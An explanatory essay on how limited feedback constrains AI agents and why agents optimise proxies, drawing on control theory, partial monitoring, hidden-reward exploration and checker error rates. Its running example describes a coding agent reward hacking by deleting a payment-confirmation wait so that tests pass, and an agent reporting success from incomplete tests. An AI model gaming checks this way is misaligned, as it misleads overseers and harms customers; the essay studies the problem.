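# How feedback limits what an agent can achieve, and why agents that cannot see outcomes optimise proxies

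## What it means to say that feedback limits an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal. Many current agents are language models with tools. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next command. Robots are also agents, and so are people in much of the theory. An agent can correct only the errors that some signal reveals to it. In many tasks that signal comes late, costs too much to collect or never comes, so people steer the agent by something easier to measure. Control engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

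An online shop's checkout fails when a customer combines a discount code with a gift card. A coding agent receives the bug report, finds the function that adds up the order, rewrites it and runs the shop's test suite (a set of small programs that call the code and compare its results with expected ones). Every test passes, the agent reports success, and the session ends. But the tests replace the payment company with a stand-in that accepts any amount. The real company refuses totals that include a fraction of a penny, which the new function sometimes produces, so some customers cannot pay and the agent never finds out.

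The *outcome* is what the work brings about in the world, as the person who asked for it would judge it with full information. In this example, it is whether customers can pay. A *feedback signal* is any information about the work that reaches the agent, or the process that trains or selects it. The passing tests are a feedback signal, but an angry email to customer service becomes one only if somebody passes it on. The test result is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome. The test suite is a *checker*, which is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores work. A sensor rule, a human rater and a second model acting as judge are also checkers, which the literature often calls verifiers. A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong work that it accepts. If ten fixes are wrong and three of them pass, the rate is 30 per cent, and the number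 of good fixes that pass does not affect it.

*Observability* is how well the available signals distinguish states of the world that differ in outcome. The shop's tests show whether a function crashes, but not whether the payment company accepts the total. A single real order with a real card would show that. Engineers call action *open-loop* when it follows a plan without looking at results, and *closed-loop* when it adjusts to the results it observes. The checkout agent's work was closed-loop with respect to the tests but open-loop with respect to the payments.

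Real failures are harder to interpret than this one. In March 2026 Amazon's shoppers could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users had flagged the problem on an outage tracker, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". A day later Fortune, relying on the *Financial Times*, described four serious incidents in one week and an internal document that had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor before someone deleted the reference. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that the cause was an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice, not faulty AI-written code. The episode is therefore weak evidence about coding agents, but it is a fair illustration of how news of a broken checkout spreads. Customers noticed first, and their reports went to a public website and to Amazon's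 managers.

### Where feedback acts

Feedback can change an agent's work at three places, and people who argue about whether an agent "has feedback" are often thinking of different ones.

Some feedback arrives during the task. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, defines coding agents as systems in which a model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it in a loop. The agent reads an error message and tries again. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so what the agent learned is usually lost when the session ends unless someone stores it.

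Feedback can also act through training, where a reward for finished attempts changes the weights and therefore how the model behaves in every later task. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a formal proving system, software that checks mathematical arguments mechanically. Silver and Sutton use "reinforcement learning" for adaptation both in the weights and within a task. Separating the two helps explain what limits an agent, because different signals may be available to each.

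In selection, somebody compares finished versions, keeps one and drops another. The versions themselves need not receive any information. For example, a shop owner might run the old and new checkout side by side for a week and keep the one with more completed orders. Programs can also select, at a much larger scale. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, proposes candidate solutions to a problem such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, scores them and builds on the good ones.

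In the checkout case, the agent could not see the failed payments during the task. They would be visible in selection, since the owner can read the sales figures, but probably not in training, because the company that built the model has no access to one shop's accounts. Outcomes can also be visible in training but not during the task. A developer who trains a model on competition mathematics has the answer key and can reward exactly the right answers, while the model has nothing to check its answers against as it works. A model trained this way may do well in an open loop.

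The three places also differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training, search or selection favours whatever scores highest. Rerunning the tests once after a typing error applies very little pressure, while keeping the best of ten thousand candidates or adjusting a model over millions of scored attempts applies a great deal.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The first claim is that missing feedback limits how good an agent's work can be. Suppose one in five of the fixes that pass the shop's tests fails with the real payment company. The agent can ship all of these fixes or hold them all back, but it cannot tell the bad ones from the good ones using the test output. More computing time does not help unless the agent uses it to gather knowledge from elsewhere, such as the payment company's documentation. The limit therefore depends on what the agent knew beforehand,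 and it may be high for a capable agent on a familiar task. Decision theory and learning theory can make such limits exact.

The second claim is that optimising a proxy can leave the outcome worse than less optimisation would have. Suppose the manager tells the agent to get every test passing, and one test keeps timing out because the code waits for the bank to confirm each payment. The agent deletes the wait. The tests now pass, but the shop starts sending out goods for payments that later bounce. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the purpose behind it. The problem can't be found by running the tests, because the agent changed the code to pass them. It might be found by a *held-out audit*, which is a check against evidence that the agent neither wrote nor can see, such as a week of bank records.

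Limited feedback and pressure to optimise a proxy can each occur without the other. An agent that writes its fix from the bug report alone, runs nothing and receives no score is limited by what it cannot see, but it has no proxy to exploit. Another agent might have full access to the live payment records but work under a manager who ranks agents by the number of bug reports they close. That agent has plenty of information about the outcome, but the ranking still rewards closing reports, so an agent that closes them carelessly will look better than one that reads the records.

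*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a rat bounty in colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials paid rat catchers for each corpse. When the corpses piled up, they switched to paying for tails and offered the general public one cent a tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released the worthless animals and the rat population surged. The officials had some evidence of how the scheme was going, because anyone could see the tailless rats, but they were paying for tails rather than for a smaller rat population.

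The idea that making a measure a target corrupts it is much older than language models. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The same year, Steven Kerr described in a management paper the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. John and colleagues classify both as proxy failure.

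Their account adds two qualifications to the second claim. First, gaming can occur without anyone intending it, because selection on an imperfect proxy is enough. Their examples include peacocks' tails and brain circuits. Second, the proxy creates a *pressure* towards divergence, which produces actual divergence only where nothing in the system counterbalances it. The claim is therefore worded "can make quality worse" rather than "will".

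The two claims also call for different remedies. An agent limited by missing feedback needs more information. If the problem is that the agent optimises a proxy, more measurement may not help, and may do harm if each new number becomes another target. It may be better to weaken the optimisation pressure or hold back some of the evidence. The two problems tend to occur together, since people usually use a proxy because the outcome is hard to see. An experiment in which an agent improves once it can run tests supports the claim that feedback limits agents, but does not settle whether agents that cannot see outcomes optimise proxies.

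### Recent statements of the idea

Several well-known practitioners proposed versions of the thesis in 2025 and 2026. These versions overlap a lot, but they concern different places where feedback acts, and most address only the first claim.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, is concerned mainly with training. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do (a sudoku) and others far harder (a diet takes a minute to invent and years to test). His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He spells out verifiability as five properties:

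- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at once;
- the check tracks true quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests takes work, but each new attempt then takes almost no effort to judge.

The evidence for this law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, and that those benchmarks were easy to verify. But he notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with. Nobody has measured the proportionality that the law claims. The law also depends heavily on the fourth property, that the check tracks quality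 closely. A check may do this well for ordinary attempts and badly for attempts that training has pushed towards a high score, which is the problem the second claim addresses.

In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that hand-written software automated whatever people could *specify*, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate whatever people can *verify*. A model can practise a task if its environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). For other tasks, developers must rely on imitation or hope that skill generalises from the tasks with rewards. He thinks this explains why the abilities of language models are so uneven, or "jagged".

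Karpathy's list of fast-moving verifiable tasks includes the time people spend watching videos, alongside mathematics and code. A platform can measure and optimise that time, but longer viewing does not necessarily mean that viewers are better entertained, and John and colleagues list time on a platform among their examples of a failing proxy. "Verifiable" in this usage means that a score exists, which does not guarantee that the score measures the outcome itself.

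Karpathy has since supported the point, in a passage Willison quotes, by comparing OpenAI's voice assistant, which handles simple questions badly, with its paid coding agent, which restructures a whole code base in an hour. Willison notes that the voice assistant runs on a much older model, so verifiability can explain only part of the difference. A later restatement of the framework, carried by MarketNews, adds a second factor, "training attention", presumably because models can still do poorly on an easily checked task if developers put little training into it.

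Silver and Sutton argue that when an expert judges an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, the result is usually "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot find strategies that the rater underestimates. This is a strong form of the first claim. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports on the taste gives a grounded signal, while an expert who only reads the recipe does not. But the signals they propose are still proxies, such as resting heart rate and step counts for health, or exam results for knowledge of a language. Silver and Sutton recognise this difficulty and suggest that users' reports of satisfaction should keep adjusting which signals count. The choice of signals then depends on human judgement again, with whatever limits that judgement has.

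The broadest statement comes from Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, in *What's Easy Now?* (May 2026). His "feedback loop hypothesis" is that coding agents will in the long term find tasks with effective feedback easy and tasks without it hard: "The availability of accurate feedback will determine the limits on their capabilities." Wei and Karpathy write about training, whereas Brooker means the feedback loop within a task, which he explains with a circuit. An operational amplifier adjusts its output until its two inputs are equal. In Brooker's circuit, one input is a voltage and the other is the amplifier's own output, squared by a multiplier. The amplifier settles when the square of its output equals the input voltage, so the circuit computes a square root, which neither part can do alone. By this analogy, a language model is a flawed component that becomes much more useful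 inside a loop of building, testing and trying again.

The analogy also shows why the word "accurate" matters in Brooker's hypothesis, a point Brooker leaves aside. If the multiplier reads 10 per cent too high, an input of 4 volts gives an output of about 1.91 volts instead of 2, yet the amplifier's inputs still match perfectly. A better amplifier would not fix this, because the error comes from the multiplier.

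Brooker predicts that storage engines, the parts of databases that keep data on disk, will prove easier for models to build than websites, which he thinks is the reverse of what most people believe. A model that writes code in one go gets closer to a decent website than to a working storage engine. Over time, though, he expects the storage engine to be easier because its requirements can be written down and checked by tools alone, while a website has to be pleasant for humans, who are slow and inconsistent judges. (He limits this to components of the size of RocksDB or InnoDB, and expects large distributed databases to stay harder.) Wei instead uses a website as an example of something easy to check: building Instagram takes a team years, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. They disagree mostly because they are judging different outcomes, since it is easier to check whether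 the buttons work than whether people find the site good to use. Even the layperson's check falls short of Wei's own standard if an agent needs thousands of verdicts, each in a few seconds.

Brooker cites his working experience as evidence but gives no measurements. He reports that agents do well where compilers give explicit errors or good benchmarks exist. He says they do poorly at software architecture and at concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and a mistake may silently corrupt data. Storage engines are highly concurrent, so his prediction depends on simulators and formal modelling tools turning those silent failures into errors that an agent can read.

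## How much an observation can improve a decision, and how fast an agent can learn

Brooker, Wei and Karpathy argue from experience and examples rather than proof. The proofs below cover small, precisely stated problems: one action after one observation, one decision to accept or reject a piece of work, and a long run of choices whose results the agent may never see. Real tasks fit the proofs' assumptions only roughly, but the proofs settle some points that the informal arguments leave vague, including how an agent can do well with no feedback at all.

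### One observation, one action

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as a furnace or an aircraft, into a wanted state. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller gains by observing the system before acting, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if it always lands heads, the entropy is zero. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

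In their model, a system starts in a state X that the controller does not know. A sensor may give the controller some information about X. The controller then makes a choice C from a fixed list of actions, and the action moves the system to a new state. Control is open-loop when C is independent of X. The bound is:

entropy removed ≤ the most that open-loop control can remove + I(X; C)

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller's choice. Each bit that the controller gathers therefore removes at most one further bit of uncertainty.

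Suppose a controller has to set a bit to 0 and can either flip it or leave it. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without a sensor, it stays equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action the controller takes, so the controller removes no entropy. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips every 1, leaves every 0 and removes the full 1 bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also works out the case of a faulty sensor. If the reading is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a controller that acts on every reading as if it were correct leaves the bit at 1 in one case out of ten. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. This equals the mutual information between the bit and the reading, and no other rule can remove more with this sensor.

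After the reading, the controller is in the same position as an open-loop controller that started with a different, usually narrower, spread of possible states. Its action can therefore remove at most the open-loop maximum from the remaining uncertainty. Someone who never saw the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as the controller is, so the final entropy is at least the entropy left after the reading, minus the open-loop maximum. Subtracting this from the starting entropy gives the bound, because the drop in entropy due to the reading is the mutual information. The proof requires the open-loop maximum to cover every possible starting distribution, not only the actual one, since the controller may face any of them after a reading.

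The open-loop term can be negative. For example, if every available action doubles the range of positions the system might be in, uncertainty grows by one bit per step without a sensor. A controller with a sensor has to gather at least one bit per step to stop that growth. Touchette and Lloyd apply this to the logistic map, a simple equation whose values vary chaotically and in which small errors grow in this way.

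### Doing well without looking

Knowledgeable agents often do well without anyone checking their work. An experienced baker can make good bread without tasting the dough, and the competition-mathematics model can work without an answer key. These cases look like counterexamples to the claim that feedback limits what an agent can achieve.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound allows for controllers that reduce uncertainty without a sensor. If the bit example has a third action, "reset", which sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, the controller can remove the full bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Adding one wouldn't help, because no uncertainty remains. The open-loop term rises from 0 to 1 because a reset sends both starting states to the same final state, whereas flipping the bit or leaving it alone keeps the two states distinct.

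Much of what people call skill works like a reset. For example, the checkout agent could round every total to a whole penny just before sending it to the payment company, without finding out which orders produce fractions of a penny. It would have to know that the company refuses fractions, but it could have learned that from documentation or in training. Prior knowledge therefore belongs to the open-loop term, and the bound limits only what observation adds to it.

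Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, gives a version of the bound for cost instead of entropy. Compared with the best plan an agent could fix in advance, any feedback strategy can lower the cost by at most some function of the mutual information between the controls and the path of the system. This function never decreases as the information increases, and it is zero when the information is zero. The best fixed plan already uses everything the agent knows at the start, so better prior knowledge lowers the cost against which the reduction is measured. An expert may therefore have little to gain from observation on a task where a novice has a lot to gain.

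Missing feedback therefore limits how much an agent can improve on its best blind effort, but it does not limit how good that effort can be. But the bound assumes the agent's knowledge is correct, and an agent without feedback cannot discover that the payment company has changed its rules.

### Bits are not the same as value

Entropy measures how predictable the final state is, not whether it is the wanted one. If the sensor in the bit example is always wrong, a controller that trusts it flips every 0 and leaves every 1, so the bit always ends at 1 instead of the target, 0. By Touchette and Lloyd's formula, this controller still removes a full bit of entropy, the maximum possible. They acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy.

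Information can also be useless for a decision. Suppose the bit starts at 1 nine times in ten and the sensor is wrong one time in ten. A controller that always flips the bit without looking brings it to 0 in 90 per cent of cases. If the controller looks and reads 1, it should still flip. If it reads 0, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping is no worse than leaving it. The reading carries about 0.21 bits of information about the system, but it cannot raise the success rate above 90 per cent.

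In some problems, an agent can reduce its error by as much as the information in its observation allows. In Bania's simplest example, the agent takes one noisy measurement of a random position error and makes one correction. For instance, a robot's gripper might typically be 10 millimetres from its mark, and its camera might have a typical error of 5 millimetres, where both figures are standard deviations of bell-shaped errors. Without the camera, the robot does best to leave the gripper where it is, which gives a mean squared error of 100 square millimetres. With the camera, it does best to move the gripper by 80 per cent of the measured distance, which reduces the mean squared error to 20, or a typical error of about 4.5 millimetres. The camera supplies 1.16 bits of information. One bit can at best halve the typical error in this problem, and the 80 per cent rule achieves the largest reduction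 that 1.16 bits allow.

Moving only 80 per cent of the measured distance matters because moving the full distance would leave the robot with the camera's whole error, a mean squared error of 25 square millimetres. If the gripper had started only 2 millimetres off, full correction would be worse than not looking at all, since it would replace an error of 2 millimetres with one of 5. Feedback improves work only if the agent weights the signal according to its quality.

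All this concerns one step. The multi-step form of the entropy bound adds up the bits from each step, and Bania calls it "very weak". It guarantees only that *some* strategy satisfies the bound, and other strategies may break it, because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and later actions. An agent can store something it learned at the first step and use it at the tenth, so counting only the new bits at each step misses part of what it knows. For a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, the bound helps explain what feedback does, but nobody could calculate it.

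In longer tasks, an agent may also have to act to get information. Bania describes a system one unit from its target whose controls may work in reverse, and gives the agent two moves. Suppose the controls are equally likely to work normally or in reverse. If the agent cannot observe the system between moves, no plan beats standing still, which leaves a squared error of 1. If it can, any first move shows which way the controls work, even a move in the wrong direction, and the second move can then land exactly on target. The agent can get this one bit of information only by moving, so an agent that plans as if it will receive no more observations has no reason to make the first move.

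### Accepting or rejecting a piece of work

Often the choice is simpler than steering, because somebody only has to accept or reject a finished piece of work. The evidence might be a test report, a reviewer's comments or a photograph from a robot's camera. Some kinds of evidence are more common when the work is good than when it is bad, but good and bad work can also produce the same evidence. The *total variation distance* measures how little the evidence from good and bad work overlaps. It is the largest difference between the probability of an event, such as "all tests pass", when the work is good and its probability when the work is bad. The distance is 0 if good and bad work produce every kind of evidence equally often, and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart.

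Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, use this distance to state a limit for agents that write their own tests, though the limit holds for any accept-or-reject rule:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The false rejection rate is the share of good work that the rule turns away.

To derive it, let A be the set of all evidence on which the rule accepts. The false acceptance rate is the probability that bad work produces evidence in A, and the false rejection rate is 1 minus the probability that good work does. Their sum is 1 minus the difference between these two probabilities. The total variation distance is the largest such difference for any set, so the sum is at least 1 minus that distance. A randomised rule is an average of deterministic rules, so it cannot do better.

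Suppose that 95 per cent of correct fixes pass the shop's tests and that 60 per cent of wrong ones pass too. If the pass or fail result is the only evidence, the distance is 0.35 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.65. Shipping everything that passes reaches this limit, because it rejects 5 per cent of correct fixes and accepts 60 per cent of wrong ones. A more cautious owner might ship only half of the passing fixes, chosen at random. The owner would then accept only 30 per cent of wrong fixes but reject 52.5 per cent of correct ones, raising the sum to 0.825.

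If the same tests always give the same result, rerunning them leaves the limit at 0.65. A different kind of evidence can lower it. Suppose the owner also puts one real order through each fix, and 99 per cent of correct fixes and 20 per cent of wrong ones handle it, independently of the test result. The limit then falls to about 0.18, which the owner reaches by shipping only the fixes that pass both checks. Guo and colleagues likewise say that any extra signal helps only as far as it separates good from bad in a way that matters in deployment.

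They also warn that the limit doesn't prove an agent's own evidence is always useless. "Evidence" here means everything the agent can see. A coding agent sees the test result, the code and perhaps the payment company's documentation. Two fixes may give the same test result while the code shows plainly which one produces fractions of a penny. A more capable agent can make better use of such clues and come closer to the limit for everything it sees, but no amount of thinking can take it below that limit. This limit may be far lower than the limit for the test result alone.

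The distance also depends on how the work was produced. If an agent keeps editing until the tests pass, every fix it submits passes. The final test result then does not distinguish right fixes from wrong ones, and the distance based on it is 0. The two error rates add up to at least 1, so the owner does no better than by ignoring the result.

### Learning from choices whose cost stays hidden

An agent that chooses many times can learn, so a few early mistakes need not matter much. *Partial monitoring* is the branch of learning theory that studies agents that choose repeatedly but may not see the resulting losses. In each round, the agent picks one of a finite number of actions, and one of a finite number of outcomes occurs. The action and outcome together determine a loss and a feedback symbol. The agent knows in advance how both are determined but sees only the symbol. Theorists judge the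 agent by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that was best in hindsight.

In the worst case, the agent learns nothing. Suppose a shop has two releases of its checkout, A and B, and must choose which to run in each of n rounds. Only one of them works with the payment company. Each is equally likely to be the one that works, and this stays fixed across all rounds. The test output is always the same, whichever release is run and whichever one works. The shop incurs a loss of 1 in each round it runs the wrong release, and no loss otherwise.

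Whatever rule the agent follows, let p be its probability of choosing A in some round. The agent's history looks the same in both worlds, so p is the same in both. The expected loss in that round is 1 − p if A is right and p if B is right, which averages to 1/2. Over n rounds the average expected loss is n/2, and so is the regret, because always choosing the right release would have lost nothing.

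*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification of all such finite problems, including some awkward cases that earlier work had left out. The classification depends on whether the agent can compare the actions that could be best. Two actions are *neighbours* if they tie for best under some mix of outcomes and a small shift in the mix can make either one the best. A problem is *globally observable* if the agent can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours using feedback from any of its actions, however large their losses. It is *locally observable* if the agent can do this using only the two neighbours and any other actions that are equally good when the two tie.

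| Class | What the agent can find out | Worst-case regret over n rounds | For a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing it needs: one action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | order n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | order n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not even globally observable | grows in proportion to n | 1,000,000 |

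The rate for easy problems leaves out logarithmic factors. Regret per round shrinks towards zero over time in the easy and hard classes, but not in the hopeless class. No finite problem has a worst-case rate between the rates of these classes.

Adding an action that reveals the outcome can move a problem from one class to another, even if the action incurs a loss. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's example, a spam filter loses 1 for each wrong label and never learns which labels were wrong, so the problem is hopeless. A third option, "don't know", incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the email was spam. With this option, the problem is hard if c is more than one half, and easy if c is above zero but no more than one half. If c is zero, the filter can choose "don't know" every time and have no regret.

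The threshold is one half because guessing has an average loss of one half per email when spam and ordinary email are equally common, which is when the filter is most unsure. If looking has a loss of one half or less, it is one of the best actions in that situation. If its loss is higher, looking is always worse than a sensible guess, so the filter has to accept extra loss each time it looks in order to learn.

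A rough calculation shows where n^(2/3) comes from. Suppose the agent makes k observations, and each adds a fixed amount to its loss. Its estimate of the difference between two actions is then off by about 1/√k, so it may lose up to about n/√k over n rounds by choosing the worse one. The total loss, k + n/√k, is smallest when k is around n^(2/3), which makes the total about n^(2/3) as well. In a locally observable problem, the actions that supply information add almost no loss when the choice is close, so the remaining loss comes from statistical noise. An agent cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1/√n in n rounds, and n mistakes of that size add up to a loss of about √n.

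*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives two examples that look alike but fall into different difficulty classes. In the first, an apple seller can taste an apple, which spoils it for sale, or sell it untasted and risk selling a rotten one. This problem is easy because tasting is the best action whenever most apples are rotten. In the second, an email filter can ask the user for the correct label, but asking incurs the same loss as a mistake. This problem is hard because asking is never the best action in its own right, so the filter does it only to learn.

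These rates describe the worst case, in which an adversary picks the outcomes and may vary them from round to round. Real problems are often easier. In the example with two releases, the world is fixed, so one real order would reveal it for good and the total loss would be c instead of n/2. Two other features of the model favour the agent. The agent knows how losses and feedback depend on the outcome, and it is compared only with the best *single* action, which may itself be poor.

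When feedback is uninformative, how well an agent does depends on whether its prior assumptions are true. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a problem with no informative feedback, in which the first action earns 1 under either outcome and the second earns nothing. An agent that is sure of these payoffs always picks the first action and has no regret. If the agent also allows for the possibility that the first action does harm and the second is better, it cannot learn from its observations which situation it is in, so every strategy has regret proportional to the number of rounds, n, in at least one of them. The feedback is equally uninformative in both versions, and only the agent's assumptions differ.

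### When the reward exists but the agent cannot see it

In most real tasks, an action changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. Partial monitoring leaves this out, but reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, includes it. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies reinforcement learning when a reward exists but the agent cannot always see it.

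In the paper's example, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far right. The agent earns the value of any coin it collects, but it sees the reward only if it has first pushed a button, which incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without ever pushing the button, but an agent that has never pushed it cannot know this.

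*Optimism*, a common method of exploration, fails here. Optimistic algorithms begin with a high estimate for everything untried and lower it when the result disappoints. This works well if rewards are visible, because the agent tries the small coin, sees the low reward and moves on. If rewards are hidden, the agent collects the small coin and sees nothing, so its estimate stays high. The large coin has an equally high estimate but is further away, and the agent knows that pressing the button reduces its reward, so it goes on collecting the small coin indefinitely. Kirschner and colleagues report that optimism also fails in some partial monitoring problems, as does Thompson sampling, another popular method, in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn guess about the world. Both methods avoid actions known to be second-best, even when only those actions would provide any information.

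Hidden rewards differ from *sparse* ones, which are visible but rare. Parisi and colleagues show this by adding a visible penalty in every empty cell that grows with the agent's distance from the large coin. The agent now gets frequent feedback that favours moving towards the large coin. It still takes the small coin, because reaching it ends the penalties sooner and its unseen value still looks as high as the large coin's.

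Their remedy is to separate exploring from collecting rewards. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. From time to time it seeks out the combination it has tried least, regardless of expected reward, and it does this less often as the counts grow. They tested the method against five alternatives in small simulated worlds, with several ways of hiding rewards and 100 runs each. Only this method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Hiding a random half of the positive and negative rewards was enough to make the optimistic agents settle on worse policies.

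The worlds in these experiments are small enough to list every situation in a table, unlike a language model's tasks. The guarantee also requires that every reward be visible under some circumstances, that the agent be able to reach those circumstances, and that any reward it sees be the true one. The hopeless cases violate these conditions, and the last condition rules out proxies. When the conditions hold, the agent can eventually stop looking because it has learned what the coins are worth.

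### One-bit and late rewards

An agent may learn very little even from a visible, truthful reward. For example, a lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations. If the lock only opens or stays shut, an agent that tries the codes in turn needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock also showed which digits were correct, ten attempts would always be enough. The agent could try 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, then enter the code it had worked out.

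A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. Identifying the lock's code takes 13.3 bits, but the first attempt supplies only about 0.0015 bits because it was almost certain to fail. For the same reason, an agent learns little from tasks that it almost always fails or almost always passes. Parisi and colleagues note that when informative rewards are sparse, an agent learns slowly or may not learn at all. A single bit at the end of a long task also doesn't show which action caused a failure, such as which of the 200 commands a coding agent ran before receiving "fail".

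A pass/fail check gives at most one bit per attempt, so it helps if the check can also rank solutions, which is Wei's fifth property of an easily verified task. Developers can also reward intermediate steps, such as the number of tests passed so far. This speeds up learning, but each intermediate reward is usually another proxy. The final pass/fail bit may be the only part of the signal that measures the outcome, so developers often have to choose between faster learning and a signal that measures what they want.

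Delayed results harm an agent less than results that never arrive. Suppose each result comes back d rounds late. The agent can run d + 1 separate learners in rotation, so that each receives its last result before its next turn. Each learner handles n/(d + 1) of the n rounds, so in a problem where regret normally grows as √n, their regrets add up to order √((d + 1)n). With a delay of 99 rounds, that is ten times the regret without delay. Regret still grows as √n, so an easy problem remains easy, but the agent needs a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

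The calculation assumes that the agent can match each result to the decision that caused it and that the problem stays the same while it waits. If the bank reports bounced payments as one monthly total, the shop may not be able to tell which of its changes caused them. Many tasks also end before any feedback arrives. A shop that changes its checkout once a day and hears about bounced payments after six weeks will have made 42 changes before the first result arrives. If the project ends after 30 changes, the agent will have made all of them open-loop, without seeing the result of any.

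## What happens when work is filtered by a checker that makes mistakes

A checker's error rates do not tell the shop's owner how many of the accepted fixes are right. That also depends on how often the agent writes a correct fix in the first place. Let p be the share of the agent's attempts that are correct, t the share of correct work that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Of all attempts, a share p·t is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)·f is wrong and passes anyway. The chance that a piece of accepted work is correct is therefore:

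p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the checker passes 95 per cent of correct fixes (t = 0.95) and 10 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.10). If the agent is right one time in five, 1,000 attempts contain 200 correct fixes, of which 190 pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 80 pass. So 70 per cent of the 270 accepted fixes are right. On a harder job, the agent might be right only one time in fifty. Then 19 correct fixes and 98 wrong ones pass out of 1,000 attempts, so 16 per cent of the accepted fixes are right, even though the checker is the same.

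Passing the check multiplies the odds that a fix is correct by t/f, which is 9.5 here. The checker already accepts 95 per cent of correct fixes, so raising t to 100 per cent would only increase the share of accepted fixes that are correct from 16 to 17 per cent on the harder job. To reach 90 per cent on that job, the owner would have to cut f, the proportion of wrong fixes the checker accepts, from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

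### Drawing more candidates

If the agent keeps trying until a fix passes, the accepted fix is still right only 16 per cent of the time. Each attempt has a chance p·t of ending the search with a correct fix and a chance (1 − p)·f of ending it with a wrong one, and the ratio between these chances is the same on every attempt.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts. It is the accuracy of accepted work multiplied by the chance that anything passes at all, which is 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. For the harder job, the numbers are:

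| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | A correct fix is submitted | A wrong fix is submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 16% | 84% |

More computing power makes the agent more likely to have something to submit. After 100 attempts, the agent has probably written a correct fix, but the checker cannot pick it out. This ceiling disappears only if f is zero, as it is for a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. False rejections then waste time but don't reduce accuracy, since the agent can try again.

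*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how an imperfect checker limits what repeated attempts can achieve on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Programs that passed the original tests failed the hidden tests more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. The effect came largely from tasks with poor original tests.

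They also gave wrong programs a cost. When a wrong program cost four times as much as a correct one was worth, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At higher costs it was sometimes zero. (For the Code Llama models accuracy fell more slowly with extra attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.)

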